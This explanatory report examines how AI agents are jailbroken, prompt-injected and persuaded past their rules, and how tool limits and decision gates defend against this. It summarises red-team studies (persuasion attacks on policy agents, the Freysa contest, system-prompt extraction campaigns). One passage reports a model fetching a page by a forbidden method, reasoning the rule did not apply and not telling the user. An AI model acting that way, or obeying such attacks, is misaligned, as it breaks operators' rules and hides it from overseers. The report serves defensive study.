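# Tool limits and decision gates as defences against prompting and persuading an AI system out of its constraints

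## Tools, gates and the ways an AI system is pressed to break its rules

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes. An agent can send an email, delete a file or transfer money by mistake, while a chatbot's errors produce only bad text. The firms that deploy agents therefore give them rules. Some people who deal with the agents want what the rules forbid, and they try to get it with tricks, hidden instructions or plain argument.

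Two kinds of defence are meant to work even when the model is prompted or persuaded to break its rules. A firm can limit the agent's tool surface, meaning the tools, credentials and network routes the agent can use. It can also put the tools behind a decision gate, a check that allows or denies a proposed action before it runs. How well these defences resist prompting and persuasion depends on where they are placed, so it helps to follow a single action from start to finish.

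### One refund, step by step

An online shop might use an AI agent to answer refund requests by chat. The agent has three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid, to the card used to pay. Refunds above £200 go to a member of staff. A customer whose £60 kettle was delivered 45 days ago writes that it has stopped working and asks for her money back.

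OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, sets out the mechanics (and lists refunds for lost orders among its sample tools). The exchange runs in five steps:

1. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a description of each tool, with the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. Here it might request the refund function, with the order number and the sum of £60.
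3. The shop's software reads the request and runs the function, and the payment provider moves the money.
4. The software sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer or makes another tool call.

The model only produces a refund request. The shop's code moves the money at step 3, so it can still reject the request even if the customer has persuaded the model. A program can easily lose this safeguard by running any request that arrives in the right format. OpenAI offers a strict mode that reliably makes tool calls match the declared format, but a refund request on day 45 can match the format and still break the shop's rules.

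*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a design in which the model proposes an action, a policy checker outside the model decides whether to allow it, and a trusted adapter executes it if allowed.

### Where a constraint can sit

The shop could put its 30-day rule in any of five places.

| Place | What the shop does | What a persuasive message can reach |
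|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Writes the rule into the instructions that accompany every message | The model, which reads the rule and the customer's argument together |
| The model's training | Relies on habits that the developer trained in, such as following the shop's instructions | The same model, and so the same habits |
| A separate model | Asks a second model to approve each refund | Whatever part of the conversation the second model reads |
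| A person | Sends the request to a member of staff | That person's judgement, often by way of the agent's own summary |
| Code outside the model | Compares the delivery date on the order record with today's date | Only the data that the code reads |

The prompt and the training shape what the model proposes. A second model, a member of staff or a piece of code can serve as a decision gate, which decides whether the proposed action goes ahead. A rule-based gate is ordinary code that returns the same answer for the same action and context. A model gate uses a language model or a trained classifier to make the decision. Removing the refund tool is also a constraint in code, since a call to it then has no function to run.

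Practitioners tend to distrust the prompt to hold rules. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. They warn that people can persuade an agent to break a limit that exists only in its prompt. They recommend default-deny at the tool call, which means that no call runs unless a rule permits it. Their advice comes without measurements.

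*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports figures from conversations that nobody had set up as attacks. Yu, Kim and Choi ran a customer-service agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated conversations in which the agent has to follow a written company policy. With the retail policy only in the prompt, 188 of the 611 tool calls that changed a record broke a clause of it (30.8%). With a rule-based gate in front of the tools, 40 of 582 did (6.9%). Both figures need some caution because the three work for the company behind the gate, and because their agent ran on a fairly small model of 26 billion parameters, so a stronger model might break fewer rules without a gate. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent can often break rules in its prompt even when nobody is trying to make it do so.

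*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how agent software constrains its calls to language models, reports that code checks 70.5% of the constraints developers implemented. Another 7.6% hold because the program withholds the capability. The total includes housekeeping, such as length limits on inputs. Developers do not seem to reserve their firmer checks for the calls that matter most, since 20.5% of constraints rest on the prompt alone where the model's output bears on a decision, compared with 22.1% elsewhere.

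### Jailbreaks, injections and open persuasion

A jailbreak is input from a user who is trying to make a model do what its training or instructions forbid. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions contained in material it reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the user may be innocent. For the refund agent, a jailbreak would come from the customer, while an injection might be in a courier's delivery note that the order tool returns.

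Checking who the customer is helps against a dishonest customer but not against a poisoned delivery note, because in that case the customer is who she claims to be. Bhattarai and Vu explain that the model has trouble telling instructions from retrieved text because both reach it as one stream, and the markers that label a passage as coming from the shop are themselves text, which an attacker can imitate. They argue that training can make the model harder to fool but cannot give it a label that nobody can forge.

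Open persuasion needs no disguise at all. The customer just makes a case, and four forms of it recur in what follows:

- Claimed authority: the customer presents himself as a manager of the shop, or says that a manager has already agreed.
- False premises: he states a delivery date that would bring the order inside the 30 days.
- Persistence: he asks again, in the same conversation or in a new one, until an answer goes his way.
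- Bargaining: he offers something in return, or makes further cooperation depend on the forbidden act.

A rule-based gate can be unaffected by all four if it takes its facts from suitable records, such as the customer's role from the login and the delivery date from the courier's record. Repeating a request does not change the gate's decision, and its rule does not take offers into account. But some facts are not in any record, such as whether the kettle really stopped working, and for those the shop has little to rely on except the customer's word.

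Bargaining can also do damage when the agent stands firm. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) tested a team of sales agents against a scripted buyer who sends a link to a confidentiality agreement and refuses to discuss anything else. The agents' rules forbid them to follow links or ask anyone to sign such agreements from the chat. In the five runs without a recovery mechanism, the agents never secured the meeting they wanted. The software ended each of those runs as soon as it detected the deadlock, so the result is little evidence of whether the agents would have found a way out in time. It does show that an agent can fail at its task because it keeps its rules, which attack statistics miss. Nakatsu and Wang class the link as a prompt injection, which is also fair, since the categories overlap and a patient attacker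 will mix them.

### Two meanings of "constitutional"

Writers on AI use the word "constitution" for two different things. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, developers use a written set of principles to train how a model behaves. A runtime constitution is a set of standing rules that the system applies while it operates, with no training involved. Nakatsu and Wang draw this distinction for their own runtime constitution, which consists of five business rules for a sales agent, including one that forbids any discount.

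A constitutional gate, in the runtime sense used here, is a decision gate that applies a written set of standing rules. Code, a model or a person may do the checking, so one can infer little from the name alone about how firm the gate is. In Nakatsu and Wang's system, the five rules go into the agents' prompts, and a second model reviews each outgoing message against them. The final check, done in code, only confirms that the message contains a question mark. On ordinary messages, then, the ban on discounts depends on the judgement of language models, even though it is written in a constitution.

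### What computer security already knew

Long before language models, engineers had to contain programs they could not trust. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force on sharing one computer among users with different security clearances. The panel worried less about outsiders breaking in than about the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who turns the system against its owner. The customer who argues with the refund agent is in much the same position, because the shop has given him access to the agent.

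The panel proposed the reference monitor, a trusted component, separate from the programs it constrains, that checks every security-relevant action against a list of what each user or program may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. He then compared a commercial operating system of the day against these requirements. The system switched off its memory checks whenever its supervisor program ran, and the supervisor, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big for anyone to examine in full.

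A language model, with its billions of learned parameters, fails the size requirement by a much wider margin. So a model's own restraint cannot serve as a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, however rarely it fails. Anderson also wrote that teams trying to break into a system could find flaws, but if a team found none, the state of the system's security was unknown. The same caution applies to every test of an AI agent in which the attackers found no flaws.

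Anderson also noted that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, communications are secure and the hardware works. If a thief logs in to the refund chat with a stolen password, the gate will apply the rules correctly but treat the thief as the account holder.

Two principles from the same decade carry over almost unchanged. Complete mediation requires every action to pass the check before it reaches its target. If the refund agent can also open a web browser and log in to the payment provider, it can bypass a gate on the refund tool. The principle also rules out relying on an approval from an hour ago if the shop has refunded the order since. Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. The refund agent needs to refund this customer's orders, but it doesn't need a key to the whole payment account. Least privilege limits what a fooled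 agent can do, though it doesn't make the agent harder to fool.

The last idea comes from an accident described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler at Tymshare, a firm that rented out computer time, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the firm's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. No single check had malfunctioned, but the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's request, and could not specify to the system which one it was using.

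A refund agent is a deputy of the same kind, since it acts with the shop's power to pay and takes directions from whoever is typing. If the refund function accepts any order number, a customer or a poisoned delivery note can supply the number of somebody else's order, and the agent can use the shop's authority to refund it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a particular object and carries the permission to use it, so that the two cannot be separated. OpenAI's guide gives advice with a similar effect, although it offers the advice as a way to reduce the model's work. Where the software already knows the order, code should supply the order number, and the refund function should not ask the model for it.

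### Why persistence matters

Researchers usually report a defence's strength as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the forbidden result occurs. Even a rate of 1% can leave a system vulnerable, because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

Let each attempt succeed with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

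1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 300 this comes to about 95%. An attacker reaches 95% after roughly 3/p attempts, which is 59 attempts if p is 5% and about 3,000 if p is 0.1%. If a defence makes p ten times smaller, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same odds. This helps a lot if attempts are slow or expensive, but very little if a script can make them overnight. The shop faces the same odds whether one person tries 300 times or 300 customers try once each.

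How bad that is depends on how much harm one success does. The refund shop can probably tolerate an occasional improper £60 refund. Bhattarai and Vu are not reassured by a 5% success rate because they are considering cases where one success may be enough to leak credentials or corrupt experimental results.

The formula is arithmetic, and real attempts are seldom independent. They can depart from it in either direction:

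- The attacker learns. An adaptive attacker studies each refusal and changes the next attempt, so the probability of success may climb as he goes. The exact expression is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. A success rate from a fixed list of attacks can badly understate this.
- The attempts share a cause. Suppose that 1% of shops have a flaw that any attempt will exploit, and the other 99% have none. The average success rate is 1%, yet 300 attempts on a shop picked at random still succeed only 1% of the time. A rule-based gate behaves like this when the action and the context stay the same: it gives the three-hundredth request the answer it gave the first, so an attacker gains nothing unless he changes one of them.
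- The defender reacts. A shop that locks an account after five refusals caps n for that account, though not for someone who can open new ones.

A gate in code therefore forces an attacker to find a case that the rule's author got wrong or a route that bypasses the check, whereas a model may give way by chance if he tries often enough. Such gaps in a rule exist, and once somebody finds one, the same attack may work every time.

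### Forbidden actions and harmful ones

Bhattarai and Vu distinguish between authorisation security, which means that a forbidden action cannot run, and overall safety, which means that no harm results, even from actions the rules allow. They claim only authorisation security for their own design, and support the claim with a formal argument that assumes the gate is correctly built and cannot be bypassed. Their position paper proposes tests but does not report any.

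A gate that denied every refund would achieve perfect authorisation security but make the agent useless, so a test must also count the legitimate work that a gate blocks. Yu and colleagues did this on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that injects instructions into an agent's everyday work. With no attack under way, the agent completed 79.2% of its tasks without their gate and 70.8% with it. This difference could be due to chance, because there were only 16 different tasks.

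Under attack, the same gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account in 288 test cases. In 8 of them, the agent still diverted a payment to someone the account holder had paid before. The policy permits payments to known payees, so the gate let these through, and the attack success rate stayed at zero. This is in-policy harm, which is harm done by an action that the rules allow. The refund agent is exposed to it every day. For example, a customer falsely claims on day 12 that a kettle has stopped working, and the login, date, sum and card are all in order. The gate allows the refund, as its rules require, and the shop loses £60.

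## Constraints that only the model enforces

If the refund shop writes its 30-day rule into the prompt and its code runs every refund the model requests, a customer only has to persuade the model to get a refund that breaks the rule. The shop can try to make the model harder to persuade by wording the prompt more carefully or by choosing a model whose developer has trained it to resist pressure. Researchers have tested both remedies, and a public game tested the basic setup with real money.

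### The Freysa contest

In November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, and anyone could pay to send it a message asking for the pot. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), Freysa's instructions prohibited it from sending the money, whatever anyone said, and stated that nothing could change this rule. The first message cost $10, each later message cost 0.78% more than the one before, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. After 195 players had sent 482 messages, one of them persuaded the agent to pay out $47,316.05.

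Other players had posed as security auditors or appealed to a higher purpose, without success. The winner made a false claim about one of the agent's functions. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, calls the game a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. In this report's terms, however, the winning message was a jailbreak, because it came from a user. Willison distrusts such contests when the prompt is secret, but Freysa's makers had published the prompt and the source code, so anyone could check the model's instructions.

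Freysa had few tools, but one of them could pay out the prize pot. Limiting the number of tools offers no protection if one of those left can perform the forbidden action. The makers could have prevented any message from moving the money by removing the payout function or having code refuse every call to it. They kept it because the contest needed a prize that somebody could win. A shop whose AI system handles refunds needs its refund function too, so it can't solve the problem just by removing tools.

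Only one of the 482 messages succeeded (0.2%), but it emptied the pot. Players kept sending messages as the fees rose. The last messages cost $444.36 each, according to Willison. With about $47,000 at stake, a message was worth sending for anyone who thought it had more than roughly a 1% chance of winning.

### Persuasion by a customer who knows the policy

One payout is little evidence of how often persuasion works in ordinary customer service. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research measured this with simulated airline and shop agents in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. They started from the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. They ran each task with an agent that had no policy, compared its actions with the correct ones and checked the differences by hand. In 20 tasks the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as cancelling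 a non-refundable ticket, and these became the airline test cases. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the specific forbidden action.

Their attacker, CRAFT, is a team of language models. One picks out the parts of the policy that bear on the request, two more plan a deceptive story and decide which facts the customer should leave out, and another carries on the conversation. The IBM team compared CRAFT with five simpler approaches, making four attempts at each case. Both the agent and the attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

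| Approach of the simulated customer | Attempts that succeeded | Cases broken at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85% |
| Emotional manipulation | 50.0% | 65% |
| Instructions to override the rules | 47.5% | 70% |
| Insistence | 47.5% | 65% |
| Plain request, no strategy | 42.5% | 60% |
| "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak | 35.0% | 50% |

Each row is based on 80 attempts, so gaps of a few points mean little. The gap between CRAFT's 70.0% and the 42.5% for a customer with no strategy is harder to attribute to chance. It comes mainly from planning, since CRAFT's rate fell to 46.6% without the module that plans the deception. But the customer with no strategy still obtained a forbidden action in 34 of 80 attempts, so many of the agent's failures were ordinary mistakes in applying the policy, like those in the NOMOS tests, and persuasion added to them.

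The table also shows that repeated attempts were far from independent. At 70% per attempt, four independent attempts would break about 99% of the cases, but CRAFT broke 85%. The plain request would have broken 89% if its attempts were independent, but it broke 60%. The agent seems to have handled some cases correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. An attacker therefore gains from finding a weak clause as well as from trying again.

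The shop agent did much better. For these tests, Nakash and colleagues added a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, and built 30 cases around it. CRAFT got past GPT-4o in only 2.5% of attempts, and past Qwen2.5, the weakest of five models, in 31.7%. Taking the same step every time may be easier for a model than applying a set of conditions about fares, insurance and dates. The 70% figure is for one agent with a complicated policy, facing an attacker who has read that policy in full. Such an attacker is plausible for a shop, since many shops publish their refund terms.

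The IBM team also tried three improvements to the prompt. They told the model that the policy outranks the customer, repeated the whole policy before each step, or repeated only the relevant clauses. Repeating only the relevant clauses worked best, but CRAFT still succeeded in more than 80% of the cases within four attempts, averaged over the five models. Telling the models that the policy outranks the customer was a weak defence because they did not consistently act on it.

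### Policy-keeping on newer models

All of CRAFT's targets date from 2024, and at least one newer model does better. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, reran the 20 airline cases on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, with the policy only in its prompt. CRAFT succeeded in 20.0% of attempts. The rate was 12.5% with one model gate and 8.7% with another. The fall from 70% to 20% is large enough to suggest a real improvement, although some of it may be due to differences in the software the two teams ran around their models. At a 20% success rate, a dishonest customer could still succeed by trying several times.

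Agents still make mistakes with honest customers, too. In 24 of the benchmark's airline tasks, a customer who isn't trying to manipulate the agent asks for something the policy forbids. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each handled 18 of these tasks correctly in all four attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 23. The benchmark also grades what the agent tells the customer, so some failures may involve no forbidden action. *PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, suggests that the policy is clear enough to follow, because agents from every vendor tested refused all 24 requests when a second model checked each proposed change.

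More detailed instructions don't reliably help. Kang and colleagues turned each policy into a flowchart and put it in GPT-5.4's prompt. The share of retail tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. In a telecoms domain, where the policy prescribes long sequences of steps, the share rose from 25.0% to 32.5%.

Reminding a model of its constraints can only help so much if it hasn't forgotten them. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested models that developed ideas over several turns while keeping to fixed constraints. Under pressure, a Gemini Flash-Lite model fell short of the constraints in 42.1% of runs after one turn and 78.9% after two, although it could still recall them when asked. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 21.1%. The gap between recalling constraints and keeping to them was much wider for the Gemini model, though the exact figures are uncertain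 because there were 38 runs per condition and another model did the scoring.

Results from a simulated bank are worse than those from the airline. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models as a bank's agent, with 17 tools and access to internal policy documents. The callers lied about who they were, what authority they had or what a payment was for. The agents stayed secure in 49.5% to 64.5% of 107 cases. In 17 of these cases, a long attack ends with a request that is unsafe only because of the caller's earlier words or failed attempts. The agents withstood 4 to 9 of those.

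A rule can also fail because the model never reads it. In the main tests, the agent received the relevant policy documents whenever it searched for them. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them among 698 documents, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

These results are preliminary. Pai and Xian ran each case once and used a language model for grading, which could fail an agent that passed a case to staff but gave the wrong reason. They did not test a matching set of honest callers, so an agent that refused everybody might have scored well. None of the four models was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and both researchers work for LeanMCP, the company whose gateway carried the traffic in the tests.

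A shop can't judge a model's resistance to attack by how well the model serves honest customers. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that most customer-service agents in one large set of tests completed 87–90% of ordinary tasks, yet direct attacks succeeded far more often against some than against others.

### Prompt defences against an attacker who learns

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacker that, unlike CRAFT, learns from one attempt to the next. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells testing of AI systems, and one member is at the University of Michigan. Their target was a chatbot with three secrets in its prompt, including a login token.

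In each round the attacker, which was built on a language model, sent ten messages, scored the replies and rewrote its best attempts for the next round. A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained word for word, 0.10 for the bot's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the prompt. A defence counted as broken when a reply scored at least 0.9, which normally meant it contained all three secrets. The results for the nine configurations were as follows.

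| Defence | How it works | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | The prompt holds the secrets without protection | 9 |
| Input filter | Code and a second model screen each incoming message | 39 |
| Security rules | The prompt forbids revealing credentials | 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | The prompt ranks itself above the user | 247 |
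| Sandwich | The rules stand at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| The five defences above, combined | Several layers, but no check on replies | Not in 500 |
| Output filter | Code blocks any reply that contains text from the prompt | Not in 500 |
| All six defences combined | The same layers plus the output filter | Not in 500 |

Some defences that later broke would have passed a short test. The sandwich defence's worst score was 0.05 after 25 rounds but 0.95 by round 277. These defences broke suddenly, after long stretches with almost no leaks. Each round number comes from a single campaign, so the exact order of the defences may be partly due to luck. Both the target and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with its built-in safety filters switched off.

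Deep and colleagues tested the output filter in three more runs alone and three with the other defences, and recorded no leaks. They count 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. The result is weaker than it looks because the filter blocks text copied from the prompt, and the scorer counts only such text as a leak. The filter would therefore already have stopped almost any leak that the scorer could detect, while an encoded or reworded secret could escape both.

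The team acknowledges this gap. They also saw attacks extract information from variations in the model's refusals. A search for copied text can't catch these attacks because the model never prints a secret. The test does support the narrower claim that persuasion can't make a string comparison miss an exact match.

One result in Deep and colleagues' study is an exception to their conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. With the five other defences in place and no output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst score was 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret got out word for word. The scorer's blind spot applies here too, and the input filter, which runs partly in code, may explain part of the result. Even so, the layers worked much better together than any did alone.

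The team also ran the unprotected prompt on newer models with their usual safeguards. GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed them too, though it took 300 rounds to reach its worst score. The unprotected prompt had no security rules, so this comparison measures the models' default caution and is little evidence of how well they keep a rule.

The paper advises firms to keep sensitive AI systems away from the public until "tools like Swept AI" have validated their safeguards, which is plainly in Swept AI's interest. Its advice to keep secrets out of prompts is easier to accept because it serves no vendor. If backend code holds the credentials, no attacker can talk the model into revealing them, because the model never receives them.

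### What training adds

A prompt can tell a model which instructions take priority, and training can make it more likely to follow that order. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank, such as a user's request that contradicts a developer's rule. An automated attacker generated new examples during training. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned through self-play to find weaknesses in other models so that the company can fix them before wider release.

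Anthropic published a system card, a developer's account of how it tested a model, for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The company reported large gains over the previous model, Opus 4.8, on the same prompt injection scenarios. The figures below are for the models with extended reasoning switched on and without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: attempts that succeeded | Opus 5: attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8: scenarios broken | Opus 5: scenarios broken |
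|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a desktop | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

The success rate per attempt fell by a factor of 8 to 13, so an attacker needs many more attempts to succeed. Persistence still worked in the coding test, where only 0.56% of attempts succeeded but about a third of the scenarios had at least one successful attack. The attacker in that test had trained against earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 might do better.

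Press coverage can make the model look stronger than it is. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across the 129 browser scenarios, but that result is for Opus 5 with model gates around it. The model alone failed in 11 of the scenarios.

Resistance also varies with the task and the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

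Differences between developers are larger still. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, a security firm that says it funds its public evaluations independently. Within 15 attacks, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The Nvidia model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Open-weight models generally did worse.

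Most of these figures concern prompt injection, where a model can learn to distrust instructions in a web page. A customer's messages are harder to deal with, because the model is supposed to act on most of them. Progress against injections doesn't necessarily carry over to these messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but when tested as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. By contrast, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded through direct chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content.

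A model can also talk itself out of a rule. Despite its gains against injections, Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's audit. In one case from Anthropic's internal use, a near-final version of Opus 5 fetched a web page using a method its system prompt forbade. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged the rule but argued that it did not apply, and it never told the user. Attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

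Trained resistance is useful even to a shop with a firm gate on its refund tool. When a customer lies about a broken kettle and the rules allow the refund, this resistance may be all that prevents the loss. It can also stop the agent from making false promises in its replies, which the gate doesn't check. But a published success rate may not apply to the shop's own customers and policy, and the shop needs to test again whenever it changes the model.

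## Limiting the tools and credentials an agent holds

A customer may talk the model into requesting a refund, but the agent can't send the money if it has no refund tool and no key to the payment account. Many agents hold tools that their work doesn't require, and *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) explains one reason. Agents often get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent's software list a server's tools and call them. If a developer connects the agent to a server in the obvious way, the model receives every tool the server offers, which could include one that deletes every message in a mailbox.

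### How a tool filter works

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, describes a proxy, a program between the agent and the tool servers, that shortens the list before the model sees it. Suppose the refund shop has one agent for delivery questions and another for refunds, and both use the same tools server. For the delivery agent, the proxy works like this:

1. The agent's software presents an identity token, a signed statement of the agent's role, which here is "delivery".
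2. The proxy checks the signature and looks up the role in a policy file, which lists the attributes that the role may use, such as "orders" and "couriers".
3. Every tool in the registry carries one or more attributes. The proxy picks out the tools that share at least one with the role.
4. The model receives only those tools. The refund tool has the attribute "payments", so the model never sees it.
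5. When the model calls a tool, the proxy compares the role with the tool's attributes again before passing the call on.

These checks don't use anything the customer writes. The filter took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to run on Uppala's test machine.

The check at step 5 is needed because a model can still try to call a forbidden tool that has been hidden from it, either by guessing the tool's name or because an injected instruction contains it. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a server that lacked this check. The server provided tools for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, and had settings that were supposed to limit agents to safe operations. Before version 3.6.0, it applied those settings to the tool list but not to the calls. The entry describes the control as "effectively cosmetic" and rates the flaw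 8.8 out of 10. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49291* describes a similar fault in another server, where a token meant only for reading could also be used to write and delete.

An organization that can run only one of the two checks should therefore keep the one made when the agent calls a tool. Filtering the list of tools is still useful because it removes a choice the model may get wrong.

Uppala wrote in May 2026 that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no built-in way to restrict tools by role. The protocol's July specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explicitly allows a server to return only the tools that the caller has permission to use, but does not require it. Some products already do more than the specification requires. For example, the software company Progress documents an MCP server that applies the same permissions to the list of tools and to each tool call.

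### Uppala's experiment

Uppala built a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services, such as Stripe for payments and GitHub for code, and wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent to go outside its role. For example, an analytics agent might get a request that called for a payment tool. A quarter of the tasks named the forbidden operation, a quarter only implied it, a quarter claimed special authority, and a quarter led up to it with a harmless request.

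Three models attempted each task under three conditions. In the first, the model was given between 71 and 182 tools, both permitted and forbidden, with no guidance. In the second, it was given the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools. The model had to choose a tool every time. The table shows how often it chose a forbidden one.

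| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Uppala acknowledges that the zeros follow from the design. The filtered list contained no forbidden tools, so a program choosing from it at random would also have scored zero. In practice the proxy could fail, but the paper reports no trial in which a model called a hidden tool and the second check had to stop it.

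The rates with no guidance come from models that had not been told any tool was off limits, so choosing a refund tool for a refund request was reasonable. Uppala nevertheless writes in the abstract that models chose forbidden tools at these rates even when instructed not to. Lee and Lee (2026) make a similar mistake in *Subjects, Not Authors*, where they cite the figures as results for control by prompt.

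The filter is best compared with the rates under an allowlist, which vary widely between models, by more than chance would explain. Claimed authority was the most effective approach against Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks with no guidance and 22% with the allowlist. For Qwen, the allowlist made no clear difference when the task only implied the forbidden operation. It chose a forbidden tool in 52% of those 50 tasks without the allowlist and 58% with it. Uppala also estimates that an allowlist for a registry of 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) to every request.

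These rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because a model that would have refused the task had to pick something. All three models are small, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, so a current flagship model might follow an allowlist more closely.

### When the model may decline

Uppala also ran the models with the option to call no tool. The models received 140 legitimate requests that their permitted tools could satisfy and 100 requests that those tools could not.

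| Model | Legitimate requests handled exactly right: no guidance | Allowlist | Filter | Impossible requests with no tool call: allowlist | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 13% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% | 35% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 99% | 99% |

With only the allowlist to restrain it, Haiku made no call on 99 of the 100 impossible requests, so it chose a forbidden tool at most once, compared with 11.5% of the time when it had to choose a tool. The forced choice may have greatly inflated Haiku's rate, but the two sets of requests differ, so the comparison doesn't show exactly by how much. Haiku also got fewer than one in five legitimate requests exactly right, so it may simply have been reluctant to call tools. Llama called a tool on 87 of the impossible requests, but Uppala doesn't say how many of those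 tools were forbidden, so it's unclear whether the forced choice inflated Llama's rate.

The filter's effect on legitimate work varied by model. Compared with the allowlist, Llama gained about 4 percentage points, Qwen lost 12 and Haiku barely changed. The proxy never rejected a permitted call, so Qwen's losses came from how it responded to a shorter list. The shorter list may have made Qwen more likely to decline requests in general, since it also declined far more of the impossible ones. Uppala warns against attributing these differences to the proxy alone. A shop would have to measure the effect on its own model.

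Even with the filter, Llama called a permitted tool on 71 of the 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. This matters if the permitted tools can do damage. For example, a shop agent with no tool for changing a delivery address might cancel the order instead.

### Narrowing the list to one request

An agent's role covers everything it may ever need to do, which is usually more than one request requires. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that further limits the agent's tools for each request. The gateway turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate that specifies which kinds of action the request justifies, on which records and within what limits. The certificate can remove rights from the agent but never add any. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, for example, the gateway hides the export tool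 and refuses any call to it, even if the agent's role includes exports.

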